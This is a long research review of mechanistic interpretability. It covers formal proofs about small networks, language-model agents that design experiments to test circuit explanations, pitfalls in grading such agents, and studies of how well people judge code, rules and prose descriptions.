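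The correction works only when what an explanation leaves out follows a known pattern, and much of it doesn't. The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying several tables of weights. In the product, the pattern favoring larger numbers is about 600 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so ignoring everything else causes little error. But when the researchers simplified each table before multiplying and assumed the leftovers combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

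Extra layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a bound of the form

e_l = K · e_(l−1) + d,

where e_l is the possible error after layer l, K is the most that a layer can magnify a difference in its input, and d is the new error that each layer adds. (K and d can vary between layers, but a constant value is enough to show the problem.) With K = 2 and d = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, about 10 after ten layers and over 10,000 after 20 (own arithmetic).

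The real errors may partly cancel and stay small, but this can't be assumed in the proof without a reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, understandable reason exists. They suggest researchers may have to accept estimates of the typical case instead of worst-case guarantees.

### How large a network the proofs reach

Two follow-up papers in 2024 studied networks with the nonlinear layers that the first networks lacked. One of them, *Modular addition without black-boxes*, examines a transformer that adds two numbers by the Pizza method. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the transformer's middle layer approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one for each neuron, and used this to bound the layer's error without running it on every input.

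*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that learned tasks such as combining two reorderings of five objects into one. The researchers wrote a checker that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed accuracy. A false explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy, but the guarantee must still hold.

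The checker ran three times faster than brute force when it used the researchers' new explanation, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The researchers couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of two earlier explanations. That counts in favour of the new one, although a cleverer proof might have given stronger guarantees for the earlier ones.

People had to write all these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one set of features. The main test was on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The method gave a meaningful bound for a single nonlinear layer, but the bound for the whole model was too loose to guarantee anything.

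For larger language models, researchers have had to limit their proofs to small regions of inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) certify how closely sparse autoencoders reproduce GPT-2's internal state when synonyms replace the words of a given sentence. They work one layer at a time because the software can't yet handle the full model. In later layers, the errors were arguably too large for meaningful interpretation.

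Retraining one autoencoder cut its certified error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20, which the researchers attribute partly to GPT-2's own sensitivity to paraphrase. The certificates cover only the features' numerical values, so they don't prove that a prose label such as "cultivating a pathogen" is right. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers similar certificates for attention, for example that the tokens receiving the most attention stay the same throughout a region.

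*BlockCert* (2025) applies a theorem, checked by the proof software Lean 4, to TinyLlama, a language model from the study of attention programs. But the error bounds for the model's individual blocks come from measurements, so the conclusion isn't proven for every input.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan's *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves, for small image networks, that a network and a stripped-down part of it give outputs within a set amount of each other everywhere in a region around a given image. The method joins the two into one larger network with a shared input and uses a verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than that amount. A successful check covers the infinitely many images in the region without running each one. The stripped-down part isn't readable code, but the same method could in principle compare a network with a program, if the program used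 only operations that the verifier can handle.

Somani used a readable program in a proof about a model the size of GPT-2, but only after changing the model. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Ordinary attention was too complicated for the solver, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that none exists. So Somani removed the model's normalisation steps, replaced two attention heads with short programs, and retrained only the parts that carry those programs' output.

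The final path through the network needed only one of the programs. The solver confirmed that this path was right on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list and stayed right under any sufficiently small disturbance of its final internal state. Running the prompts would have been enough to check the answers, but not to check that they stayed right under every such disturbance, because there are infinitely many.

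This proof does not show how the model originally solved the task. Before the programs were inserted, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right with both chosen heads switched off, so it already had another way to find most of the answers. Nobody appears to have proved that a readable program matches part of an unmodified large language model on every possible input.

### From a sentence to a theorem

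A proof can use a formal description without changing it, and a failed proof can be as useful as a successful one. Somani tested a program proposed as a description of how part of a network tracks quotation marks. The program had agreed with that part of the network on every example in a finite set, but a solver then found an input on which it was wrong. Given an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the program chose a double quotation mark to close, while the part of the network chose a single one.

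To prove a prose description correct, someone first has to translate it into a formal statement. This is fairly easy for "outputs the largest number". The statement has to specify which inputs count, that the network's output is its highest-scoring answer, and how often the network may be wrong.

"The head copies the number it attends to" is harder. Strictly translated, it means that attending to any number t raises t's score more than any other answer's. In the networks that Gross and colleagues trained, this is typically false for numbers below about 7. A translation restricted to larger numbers would be true, and the exception hardly affects accuracy, since only about one input in 7,000 has all four numbers below 7 (own arithmetic). Both translations are reasonable readings of the sentence, but only the restricted one can be proved.

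Translating "fires on years" into a formal statement would be most of the work. One possible translation is a pattern that matches 1900 to 2099, but a proof that a neuron follows it would not show whether the neuron treats "753 BC" as a year. A better translation would need a formal account of how English marks dates. Researchers could instead have a language model decide what counts as a year, but the theorem would then be a comparison of two neural networks, and someone would still have to check the language model's judgments.

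Proof software can check every step that follows from the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement has the same meaning as the sentence. People have to check this by reading the two side by side and trying cases such as "753 BC" on both.

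## Prose claims tested by experiments that an agent writes

Code can test a claim about a network component even if the claim is written in English rather than as a theorem. A researcher works out what the claim predicts, then writes a program that changes the network to see whether the prediction holds. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work by hand, but language-model agents can now write both the claim and the test. The agents in FIND could only feed inputs to a hidden function, while newer agents can also record and alter a network's internal activity.

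### HYVE, step by step

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent called HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). It starts with a circuit (a set of components that together carry out a task) and a few examples of the task's inputs and outputs. It then works through the circuit one component at a time.

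One of their networks reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c x a" it should output 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The circuit has two components, an attention head and an MLP, which is a layer that processes each token separately. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, HYVE examined the MLP as follows:

1. It wrote code to record the MLP's output on different letters. The output for "x" differed from the others by about 2.65, while the outputs for other letters differed from one another by 0.07 at most.
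2. It wrote a hypothesis, that the MLP detects whether a token is "x" and signals the answer in the same way at every position.
3. It planned an experiment, which was to replace the MLP's output on an "x" with its output on another letter, and then do the reverse. If the hypothesis is right, the network should count as though the letter itself had changed.
4. It wrote and ran the code. The two replacements had about 97% and 99% of the full effect.
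5. It accepted the hypothesis.

When the evidence contradicts a hypothesis, HYVE writes another that takes the failure into account. It can try up to three hypotheses per component. Under its instructions, an ambiguous result counts as a refutation, which is a sensible precaution. But if all three hypotheses fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and bases its final description on that.

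Khan and colleagues say that each plan specifies the result that would support or refute the hypothesis, but in their published prompt they ask only for the result to expect if the hypothesis is correct. This matters because many false hypotheses lead to the same prediction as the true one. For example, "performance will drop if we remove this component" follows from almost any claim about a component that the network needs.

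### Scores on 84 small circuits

HYVE's test set has 84 small transformers with a total of 163 components. They come from InterpBench, an earlier collection whose creators wrote each task as a RASP program, compiled it into a network, and retrained the network to make its weights more natural while keeping each step of the program in a known component. The correct description of each component is therefore a line of code, which Khan and colleagues translated by hand into an English note. They also gave each component one of five role labels. HYVE receives the list of labels only after it has finished testing its hypotheses.

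Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared HYVE's descriptions with the notes. Each model marked each description wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower of the two marks counted.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
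| Correct descriptions of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without an error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The role labels are easier than they look, because many can be guessed from the component type. In this test set, every attention head is either an "aggregator", which summarises several positions, or a "router", which moves content between positions. The other three labels apply only to MLPs. Calling every head an aggregator and every MLP a "mapper", the most common label, would get 104 of the 163 right (64%, own arithmetic) without examining any network. Qwen's 67% is only 3 points above that baseline, and Claude's 79% is 15 points above it.

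The scores for describing the whole task have a similar problem, because an agent can often work out the task from the examples. HYVE's instructions are to trust the examples when they conflict with the mechanisms it found. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without imposing HYVE's procedure. Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HYVE did, at 0.767, but it ran a causal experiment in only 15 of the 31 cases. It relied on observation in 12 and never loaded the network in the other four.

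Descriptions of single components are the best measure here, and even these depend less on the experiments than one might expect. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage and used HYVE's first hypothesis as its answer, quality fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with Claude and from 0.59 to 0.53 with Gemini, but by only 0.01 with GPT-5.4 and Qwen. Most of the score comes from a good first guess. Khan and colleagues still think that nobody should accept a mechanistic explanation without a causal test. I think they're right, because a lucky guess can be worded exactly like a confirmed claim.

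Testing helped GPT-5.4 so little partly because nearly half of its code failed. Common mistakes across the models included using tables of the wrong shape, misusing helper functions and forgetting that a start marker shifts every position by one. Most such errors stop the program, which makes them visible, but a position error may let it run and return a plausible number for the wrong token.

### Testing the part that is easy to test

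Code can also run without errors yet test very little of the prose claim. For example, HYVE hypothesized that the attention head in the "x" network reads the MLP's signals from earlier positions and outputs the running fraction of x's. It planned to replace the head's output with an average and check how the damage varied with the fraction. That would show that the network needs the head, but the result would also fit many other accounts of what the head does.

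HYVE's final description of this head included the claim that it attends preferentially to x's. In fact, the head attends equally to every position so far. The planned experiment couldn't have exposed the error, but a little arithmetic could have. In "c x a c", equal attention gives an average of 1/4, which is the right answer. If the "x" received twice as much attention as each other letter, the average would be 2/5. The table lists what it would take to test the whole description. (The second column is an own suggestion.)

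| Part of the description | Result that would refute it | Did the plan test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The network needs this head | Replacing its output changes nothing | Yes |
| It reads the MLP's signal | Changing that signal doesn't affect the head's output | No |
| It attends more to x's | Its attention weights are equal | No |
| It outputs the running fraction | The damage doesn't vary with the fraction | Partly |

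Other plans left more of the hypothesis untested. For a network that detects spam words, one hypothesis was that an MLP combines information from earlier tokens. The plan was to disrupt the MLP on spam words and look for a drop in performance, which doesn't test whether the MLP uses earlier tokens. For a network that multiplies each number by the length of the list, another hypothesis was that the MLP "applies a non-linear transformation to each token". That is true of practically any MLP, so no experiment on this one could have refuted it.

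Two people rated each model's experiment plans for 17 components from 0 (doesn't test the hypothesis) to 2 (tests it directly), and the lower of the two ratings counted. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments but often failed to run them, while Claude reliably ran weaker ones.

These ratings are not very reliable, though. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two raters scored 0.83 on whether the final descriptions were right, but only 0.37 on whether a planned experiment tested a given sentence. As with a proof, someone still has to decide what the sentence means before code can test it.

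### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

HYVE also examined ten components that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, may use to complete prompts such as "20+30+40=". Khan and colleagues derived the reference descriptions from their own experiments, and three people rated HYVE's answers.

| Underlying model | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
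| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the small circuits, but here it got only one of the ten components right. Four of the ten appear to carry the answer but make almost no difference when removed. For example, removing the MLP in layer 31 lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Gemini often mistook such signals for causes. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that scores on small artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones.

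The loop worked best on a head in layer 16. Claude first hypothesized that this head is the main carrier of the third number. Removing the head didn't reduce accuracy, so HYVE rejected the hypothesis. An agent that stopped there would have concluded that the head does nothing. Claude then hypothesized that the head is a backup that matters only when two stronger heads are disabled. HYVE removed all three, and accuracy fell further, as predicted. In Khan and colleagues' own measurements, removing this head after the other two lowered accuracy from 41% to 12%.

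HYVE predicted that removing the head that carries the second number would make the wrong answers cluster near the sum of the first and third numbers, so near 60 in the example above. The published summary of the run reports that accuracy dropped sharply and recovered when the head's activity was restored. It does not report where the wrong answers fell, which was the part of the prediction that could have distinguished this head from any other important one.

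Running HYVE on all 84 small circuits cost about $34 with Gemini and $148 with Claude, or 21 and 91 cents per component (own arithmetic). Hayes and colleagues paid less per attention head, but they could run the same test on every head, while HYVE has to write a new experiment for each hypothesis.

### When the agent's own tests decide the winner

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses a similar loop for sparse autoencoder features. The agent, like SAGE, writes text to test its descriptions. For each description, it runs 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that shouldn't, and calculates seven scores. A causal test is available, but by default it doesn't affect the ranking.

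The loop can correct serious omissions. The initial description of one feature was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After revision, the agent described it as informal French in that setting. The first description had omitted the language of the text, the main thing the feature responded to.

The overall results are less convincing. A revised description ranked first for about 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. But each ranking included up to four revisions and only one original. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. Because the revisions resemble one another, the rate expected by chance is probably somewhere between 50% and 80% (own arithmetic). As with SAGE, even a clear win would partly reflect fitting to the test, because the agent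 used the same seven scores to guide its revisions.

### Published explanations as an answer key

Grading an agent's explanations against those that human experts have published avoids that circularity but has its own problems. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this on six published circuits. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, ran an average of 14.2 experiments or other tool calls per component. GPT-5, acting as the judge, then matched the agent's description of each component to one of the experts' descriptions for that circuit.

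By this measure, the agent was competitive with the experts, though it seldom fully agreed with them. It was no better overall than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its description in one go. Haklay and colleagues then examined how informative the scores were.

The expert descriptions used to grade an agent can be wrong. Experts had described a head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as attending to the previous token. The agent didn't find this consistently, so the researchers checked 150 texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In another circuit, which keeps track of which object is in which box, experts had put 40 heads in a group that supposedly fetches the right object. Over 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most to the right object at least half the time (own count from the paper's table). One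 did so in just 2% of examples, so an agent that described that head accurately would lose marks.

As in FIND, the judge answers a multiple-choice question, and some versions are very easy. The circuit for comparing years has only two expert descriptions, one for all the heads and one for all the MLPs, so a judge could match every component correctly just by knowing whether it is a head or an MLP.

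The score also doesn't reflect how the agent reached its answer. The agent designed new prompts to challenge its hypotheses, which the simpler system couldn't do, but the two received similar scores. Haklay and colleagues regard the agent's experiments as an advantage that this kind of evaluation doesn't reward.

The agent may also already know the answers. One of the six tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for this task without giving it any data, it listed the heads and their jobs, including the three that copy the correct name. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the published account. During the experiments, Claude never said it recognised the task, and it mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary. Claude didn't recognise the circuit for objects in boxes, but it still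 guessed a mechanism broadly like the published one.

To test how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled versions of them. Its accuracy on the "Mary and John" circuit fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled. Below that level, Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or found the real pattern despite the noise. The eventual fall shows that it wasn't relying on memory alone. Khan and colleagues mostly avoided the problem of memory by using little-known artificial circuits and leaving out the "Mary and John" task.

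### A score that needs no answer key

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no expert descriptions. Their agent groups a circuit's components that supposedly do the same job. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's predictions. The researchers separately swap the weights that determine where the heads attend and those that determine what they copy, then average the two changes in predictions to get a distance between the heads.

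They then calculate a silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a set of groups fits the distances. If a is a head's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

A head at a distance of 0.2 from its own group and 0.3 from the next one scores 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the averages for each circuit.

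| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Simpler system's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John", GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| "Mary and John", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The score separates random groups from the experts' groups in every circuit. It also tends to be higher for groupings that agree with the experts', though the rank correlation ranges from 0.74 in the first circuit to 0.03 in the second. The agent's average groupings are much closer to the experts' in some circuits than in others.

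The silhouette score can show that some heads belong together, but it doesn't test the descriptions of what they do, because it doesn't use them. The score would stay the same if the agent swapped the descriptions of two groups or replaced both with nonsense, so somebody still has to test the descriptions. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept that leaves several of the problems unsolved.

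### Turning the sentence into a program

Instead of writing an experiment about a sentence, an agent can translate the sentence into a program and check the program's outputs. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, did this with GPT-4 on puzzles that give a few inputs and outputs and ask for the hidden rule. GPT-4 wrote possible rules in English, turned them into Python and ran the programs on the examples. In the comparison runs, it wrote Python directly. (The percentages are now of historical interest, since current models are far stronger.)

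| Puzzles | Python only | English first, then Python |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured grids (ARC) | 23% | 30% |
| Single rows of coloured cells (1D-ARC) | 61.1% | 73.1% |
| Lists of numbers | 59% | 69% |
| Strings of text | 94.3% | 94.3% |

The gain on coloured grids is doubtful. GPT-4 had three chances to correct its programs in the English-first version, but Wang and colleagues describe no corrections for the Python-only version. Without corrections, the English-first version solved 24 of the 100 puzzles, one more than Python alone. The gains on rows and number lists are better evidence. GPT-4 wrote 64 programs per puzzle in both versions for the lists, and for the rows it wrote more programs in the Python-only version, which still did worse. Writing a sentence first seems to help a model find the rule, unless the rule is easy enough to program straight away.

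The study also makes a rare comparison between reading and running the same descriptions. Wang and colleagues took rules that people had written in English for the coloured grids. When GPT-4 read a rule and produced the answer itself, it solved 19% of the puzzles. When it turned the same rules into Python, it solved 38% without corrections and 45% with them. The comparison favours code somewhat, because GPT-4 wrote eight programs for each rule and could discard those that failed on the examples. Still, readers make mistakes when they apply a rule to a grid cell by cell, and running a program avoids those mistakes.

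But a program's result doesn't always show whether the sentence behind it is true. GPT-4 wrote English rules for the 100 grid puzzles, and a person picked out a correct rule for 49 of them. Only 33 of these 49 rules led to a correct program, so a researcher who judged each rule by its program would have rejected 16 true descriptions. In one puzzle, GPT-4 misunderstood the phrase "color pattern" in a rule written by a person, but succeeded with its own wording, which mentioned a "3x3 colored square".

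A vague description can just as easily pass a test it should fail. One of GPT-4's rules said to expand or duplicate a shape "according to the specified pattern" without specifying a pattern. It still led to a correct program, because GPT-4 could see the examples while writing the code and filled in what the rule left out. A researcher who looks at examples while translating a vague description of a neuron into code could also get an accurate program and wrongly conclude that the description was accurate. This can't happen if the translator sees only the description, but more of the true but loosely worded descriptions will then fail.

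### Concepts that plain code can't capture

Some sentences have no good translation into ordinary code. FIND includes a function that responds to words related to Greek mythology. An explainer who had to describe it in plain Python might write:

```python
NAMES = {"zeus", "athena", "apollo", "hermes", "icarus"}

def fires(text):
    return any(word in NAMES for word in text.lower().split())
```

A second program could pass the text to a language model and ask whether it is related to Greek mythology. The table compares what the two would probably return. (The programs and texts are invented.)

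| Text | List of names | Question to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| "Athena sprang from her father's head" | fires | fires |
| "Hermes raised the price of its handbags" | fires | silent |
| "he flew too near the sun on wings of wax" | silent | fires |
| "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon" | fires | depends on the model |

Adding "wax" to the list would catch the third text, but also texts about candles. A rule that ignores "Hermes" near "handbags" would need similar rules for scarves and perfume. These additions make the program longer without bringing it much closer to the concept, because the texts share a meaning rather than a set of words. If a real component responded only to the names, however, the list would be the better description.

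Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, use the second kind of program throughout. (This is not the Zhong who wrote Clock and Pizza.) They write a condition in English, such as "is sports-related", and have a language model return 1 if it's true of a text and 0 if it isn't, so that they can use the results in ordinary mathematics. In one of their examples, "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" a weight of 3, so an English text about cooking scores −5 and a Spanish text about football scores 3. The weights and the sum are as exact as any program, and prose is needed only for the two conditions.

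The researchers designed the method to describe large collections of text, and suggest that it could also explain what activates a neuron. It can produce clearer labels than older methods that describe a topic by its most typical words. One such method labelled a group of ChatGPT requests "ar prompt description detailed", and the researchers had to read the requests to discover that people were asking for prompts for an image generator. Their own method labelled the same kind of request "requesting graphic design prompts".

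However, a program that calls a language model also makes that model's mistakes. In one test, Zhong and colleagues compared the labels their method found with the known topics of encyclopedia articles. For articles about films, it found the correct label, "film", but the articles that the model matched to that label agreed with the known set with an F1 score of only 0.91. For articles about athletes, it found the looser label "sports" and scored 0.98. The paper doesn't explain the lower score for "film". The wording can't be the cause, since the label was correct, so the model that applied it may have classified some articles differently from the people who sorted them.

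Mistakes also add up when a program relies on a language model's answers to several questions. If each answer is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a program that needs ten answers gets all of them right only about 60% of the time. A different language model may also give different answers, as a different reader might.

The hardest errors to notice are those the language model shares with the network under study. Suppose both treat Mars, a Roman god, as Greek. The program's output will match the component's activity on every text about Mars, and the description "related to Greek mythology" will get a perfect score. A person who knows that Mars is Roman will read the same description and wrongly expect the component not to activate on those texts.

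## How well people check formal and prose statements

People may read a description differently from a language model, so researchers also need to test descriptions on people. For a person, "easy to check" can mean three things. One line of the adder that MIPS recovered is `carry = carry + p + q > 1`. A person could predict a single output of this line, such as the carry when all three bits are 1, look for an error in it, such as a final 0 instead of 1, or judge whether the whole program adds every pair of numbers correctly.

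The experiments below tested people on tasks like these, using rules, code and English. None used descriptions of network components, so they are only indirect evidence about interpretability.

### Predicting one output

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how the length and structure of a set of rules affect the people who use it. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. One example is "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables". By the researchers' convention, the left side means that the alien is either calm in any weather or grumpy in the rain. In ordinary English, the same words could also mean that it has to be raining. Participants also had a list of which foods counted as dairy, vegetables and so on.

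Participants had to predict a suitable food or medicine, judge whether a suggested one was suitable, or say whether a change in the circumstances would alter that judgement. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. They excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions. The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer when the rules were more complicated.

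| Change to the rules | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each line's output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Concepts defined separately and used by name | 13 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Only the two effects of new concepts were significant in both settings, and repetition had no significant effect in either. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy. However, Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and in their pilot studies time pressure made people much less accurate. Complicated rules may therefore lead to more mistakes when people are in a hurry.

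Participants were faster when the rules spelled out a concept's definition each time instead of using its name. This is relevant to programs, which often define a helper function once and then call it by name. But every question in that experiment required all the concepts, whereas someone reading a longer program can often skip the helpers that don't matter.

The length effect looks small, but the longest rule sets had only ten lines. If every extra line still added a second, each prediction for a feature that needs about 100 rules would take about a minute and a half longer than with ten. This figure is this report's own calculation and lies far outside the tested range.

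The study's only evidence about prose comes from informal pilots, in which rules seemed easier to follow than the same content in paragraphs, so the main experiment didn't include paragraphs. People can still predict well from good prose, as FIND's human readers did when they had the true descriptions. For a person who only reads, the evidence slightly favours rules over prose. If the person can run a program, code has a much clearer advantage, because the computer makes the prediction.

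### Hypotheses that experts found clear

Prose can also seem easy to apply when it isn't. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a large language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. They collected prose hypotheses about how its play changed during training, such as that it increasingly spoke like an emperor.

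Some hypotheses came from a language model that summarised the games. Others came from sparse autoencoder features whose activity rose or fell during training. These features belonged to Gemma, a separate model that the researchers ran on the transcripts, so the hypotheses describe the trained model's behaviour rather than its components. The researchers also grouped similar features and wrote one hypothesis for each group.

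Three experts rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. Among other things, they judged whether they could easily and unambiguously apply each hypothesis to new examples. Yan and colleagues then tested whether hypotheses helped with new examples. They showed 32 people pairs of short game excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. Each person answered five pairs without a hypothesis and the same five with one. Language models took a similar test.

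| Source of the hypotheses | Experts' rating for clarity | Significantly helped language models | Raised people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of games | 0.86 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Groups of features | 0.83 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.72 | 9 of 20 | not tested |

The experts rated the summary hypotheses as the clearest, but five of the six that people tried made them less accurate. Of all 18 hypotheses in the human test, eight raised accuracy and ten lowered it. The reported changes all appear to use a single baseline of about 48%, close to guessing, and average accuracy with a hypothesis was also about 48%. It was about 57% for the groups of features and 32% for the summaries. (These averages are own arithmetic and count each hypothesis equally.)

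The results for individual hypotheses are very uncertain. People gave 277 answers, but only about eight per hypothesis came from people who could see that hypothesis. With so few answers, someone who guessed every time would often score 18 points above or below chance (own arithmetic). A hypothesis about dividing the map into "your area" and "my area" raised accuracy to 100%, but accuracy could easily be lower in a larger study.

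Yan and colleagues think the excerpts were too short for the summary hypotheses, which often concern a whole game. Some pairs also contained no example of the behaviour described. One hypothesis, that the model increasingly negotiated in foreign languages, had this problem and lowered people's accuracy by 28 points. A similar hypothesis had raised the language models' accuracy by 34 points, so their success didn't predict how people would do.

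Some people may also have mixed up the direction of the change. Three of the hypotheses that lowered accuracy said that something decreases with training. One of them said that the model has less trouble submitting its moves as training goes on, so a person who sees that trouble in one excerpt has to choose the other excerpt as the later one. Every answer for that hypothesis was wrong.

The experts knew the training process well, and different people took the test. But the experts rated almost exactly the ability that the second study measured, and their favourable ratings didn't match its results. Yan and colleagues used keyword counts to check some of the features, but didn't test whether a list of keywords would have helped people more than the prose.

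### Finding an error in code

To find an error, a person often has to think of an input that reveals it. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions that language models had written. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and stops the program if it isn't. Each programmer judged ten assertions, assuming the function was right.

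The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, where guessing would get 50%. If half of all assertions are wrong, about 41% of those the programmers accept would be wrong (own arithmetic). Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy.

One function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. This is its incorrect assertion, with clearer names:

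```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in first
    if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong. It fails when the first list repeats a number that is also in the second. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion expects [1, 1]. Running the assertion on those lists would reveal the error, but it passes both examples in the function's documentation because neither has a repeated number in the first list (own check).

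The correct assertion for the same function has a different weakness. It requires every number in the result to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted without repeats. An empty list always meets those conditions, so the assertion would also accept a function that always returns an empty list (own observation). Kaufman and colleagues had the programmers rate how completely each assertion captured its function. For correct assertions, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.18 with a measure of how many bugs the assertion could catch. People seem to notice when a true statement leaves a lot out, but not very reliably.

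The experiment also tested whether prose helps by giving some assertions no comment and others an English comment that matched the code exactly, claimed too much, claimed too little, or did both. Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when exact. The comments that claimed too little did the most harm. One of these, on the correct assertion above, left out the requirement that numbers not repeat.

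| | No comment | Comment that claims too little |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.7% | 54.3% |
| Confidence out of 5 | 3.99 | 4.25 |

The rise in confidence is statistically significant, but accuracy with these comments was significantly lower only in comparison with exact comments. So incomplete prose made programmers more confident and may also have made them less accurate. This is worrying for descriptions of networks, because the comments in Hayes and colleagues' attention programs also left out special cases.

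Kaufman and colleagues also listened to ten other programmers think aloud while they judged 50 assertions, all with exact comments. In 31 cases, the programmers mainly read the English first and then looked for the same conditions in the code. That approach works well for finding a missing condition but less well for finding one that is present but subtly wrong. When the programmers rejected an assertion, they usually worked through an input on which it failed, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. They were therefore less likely to try inputs on an assertion that looked right.

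Programmers may act on the extra confidence. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) studied whether comments affect how often programmers adopt AI-written JavaScript. The study examined the code programmers submitted instead of asking what they intended to do. Kaufman and colleagues cite it as evidence that comments can increase adoption.

Accurate prose helps people understand code, even if it doesn't help them find errors. In *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension*, Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy (2025) gave some of 56 participants code labelled with the algorithm's name and some information about it. Comprehension scores improved by a median of about 23%, with no change in the time people took. Such a label describes what the code is supposed to do, which is useful when the code does it, but someone looking for an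 error has to notice where the code does something else.

People who can't program have to rely on descriptions in some form other than code. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested how well business users judged English explanations of AI-written code. The study suggests that forms other than natural language may lead to more reliable judgments, which fits earlier successes with visual editors and with spreadsheets that split a calculation into helper columns.

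The evidence doesn't favour adding prose to code for finding errors, and it doesn't show whether code alone is better than prose alone. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, nobody judged an English statement without the code, and even the programmers who saw no comment had the function's documentation in English.

### Judging what a specification guarantees

A claim about every possible input is harder still to check, because one good example doesn't prove it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could judge such claims about robots in a simple game of capture the flag. The blue robots win if they reach the flag and bring it home without running into a red robot. Participants read a specification, a set of rules for the blue robots' movements, and decided whether every plan that obeyed it would win.

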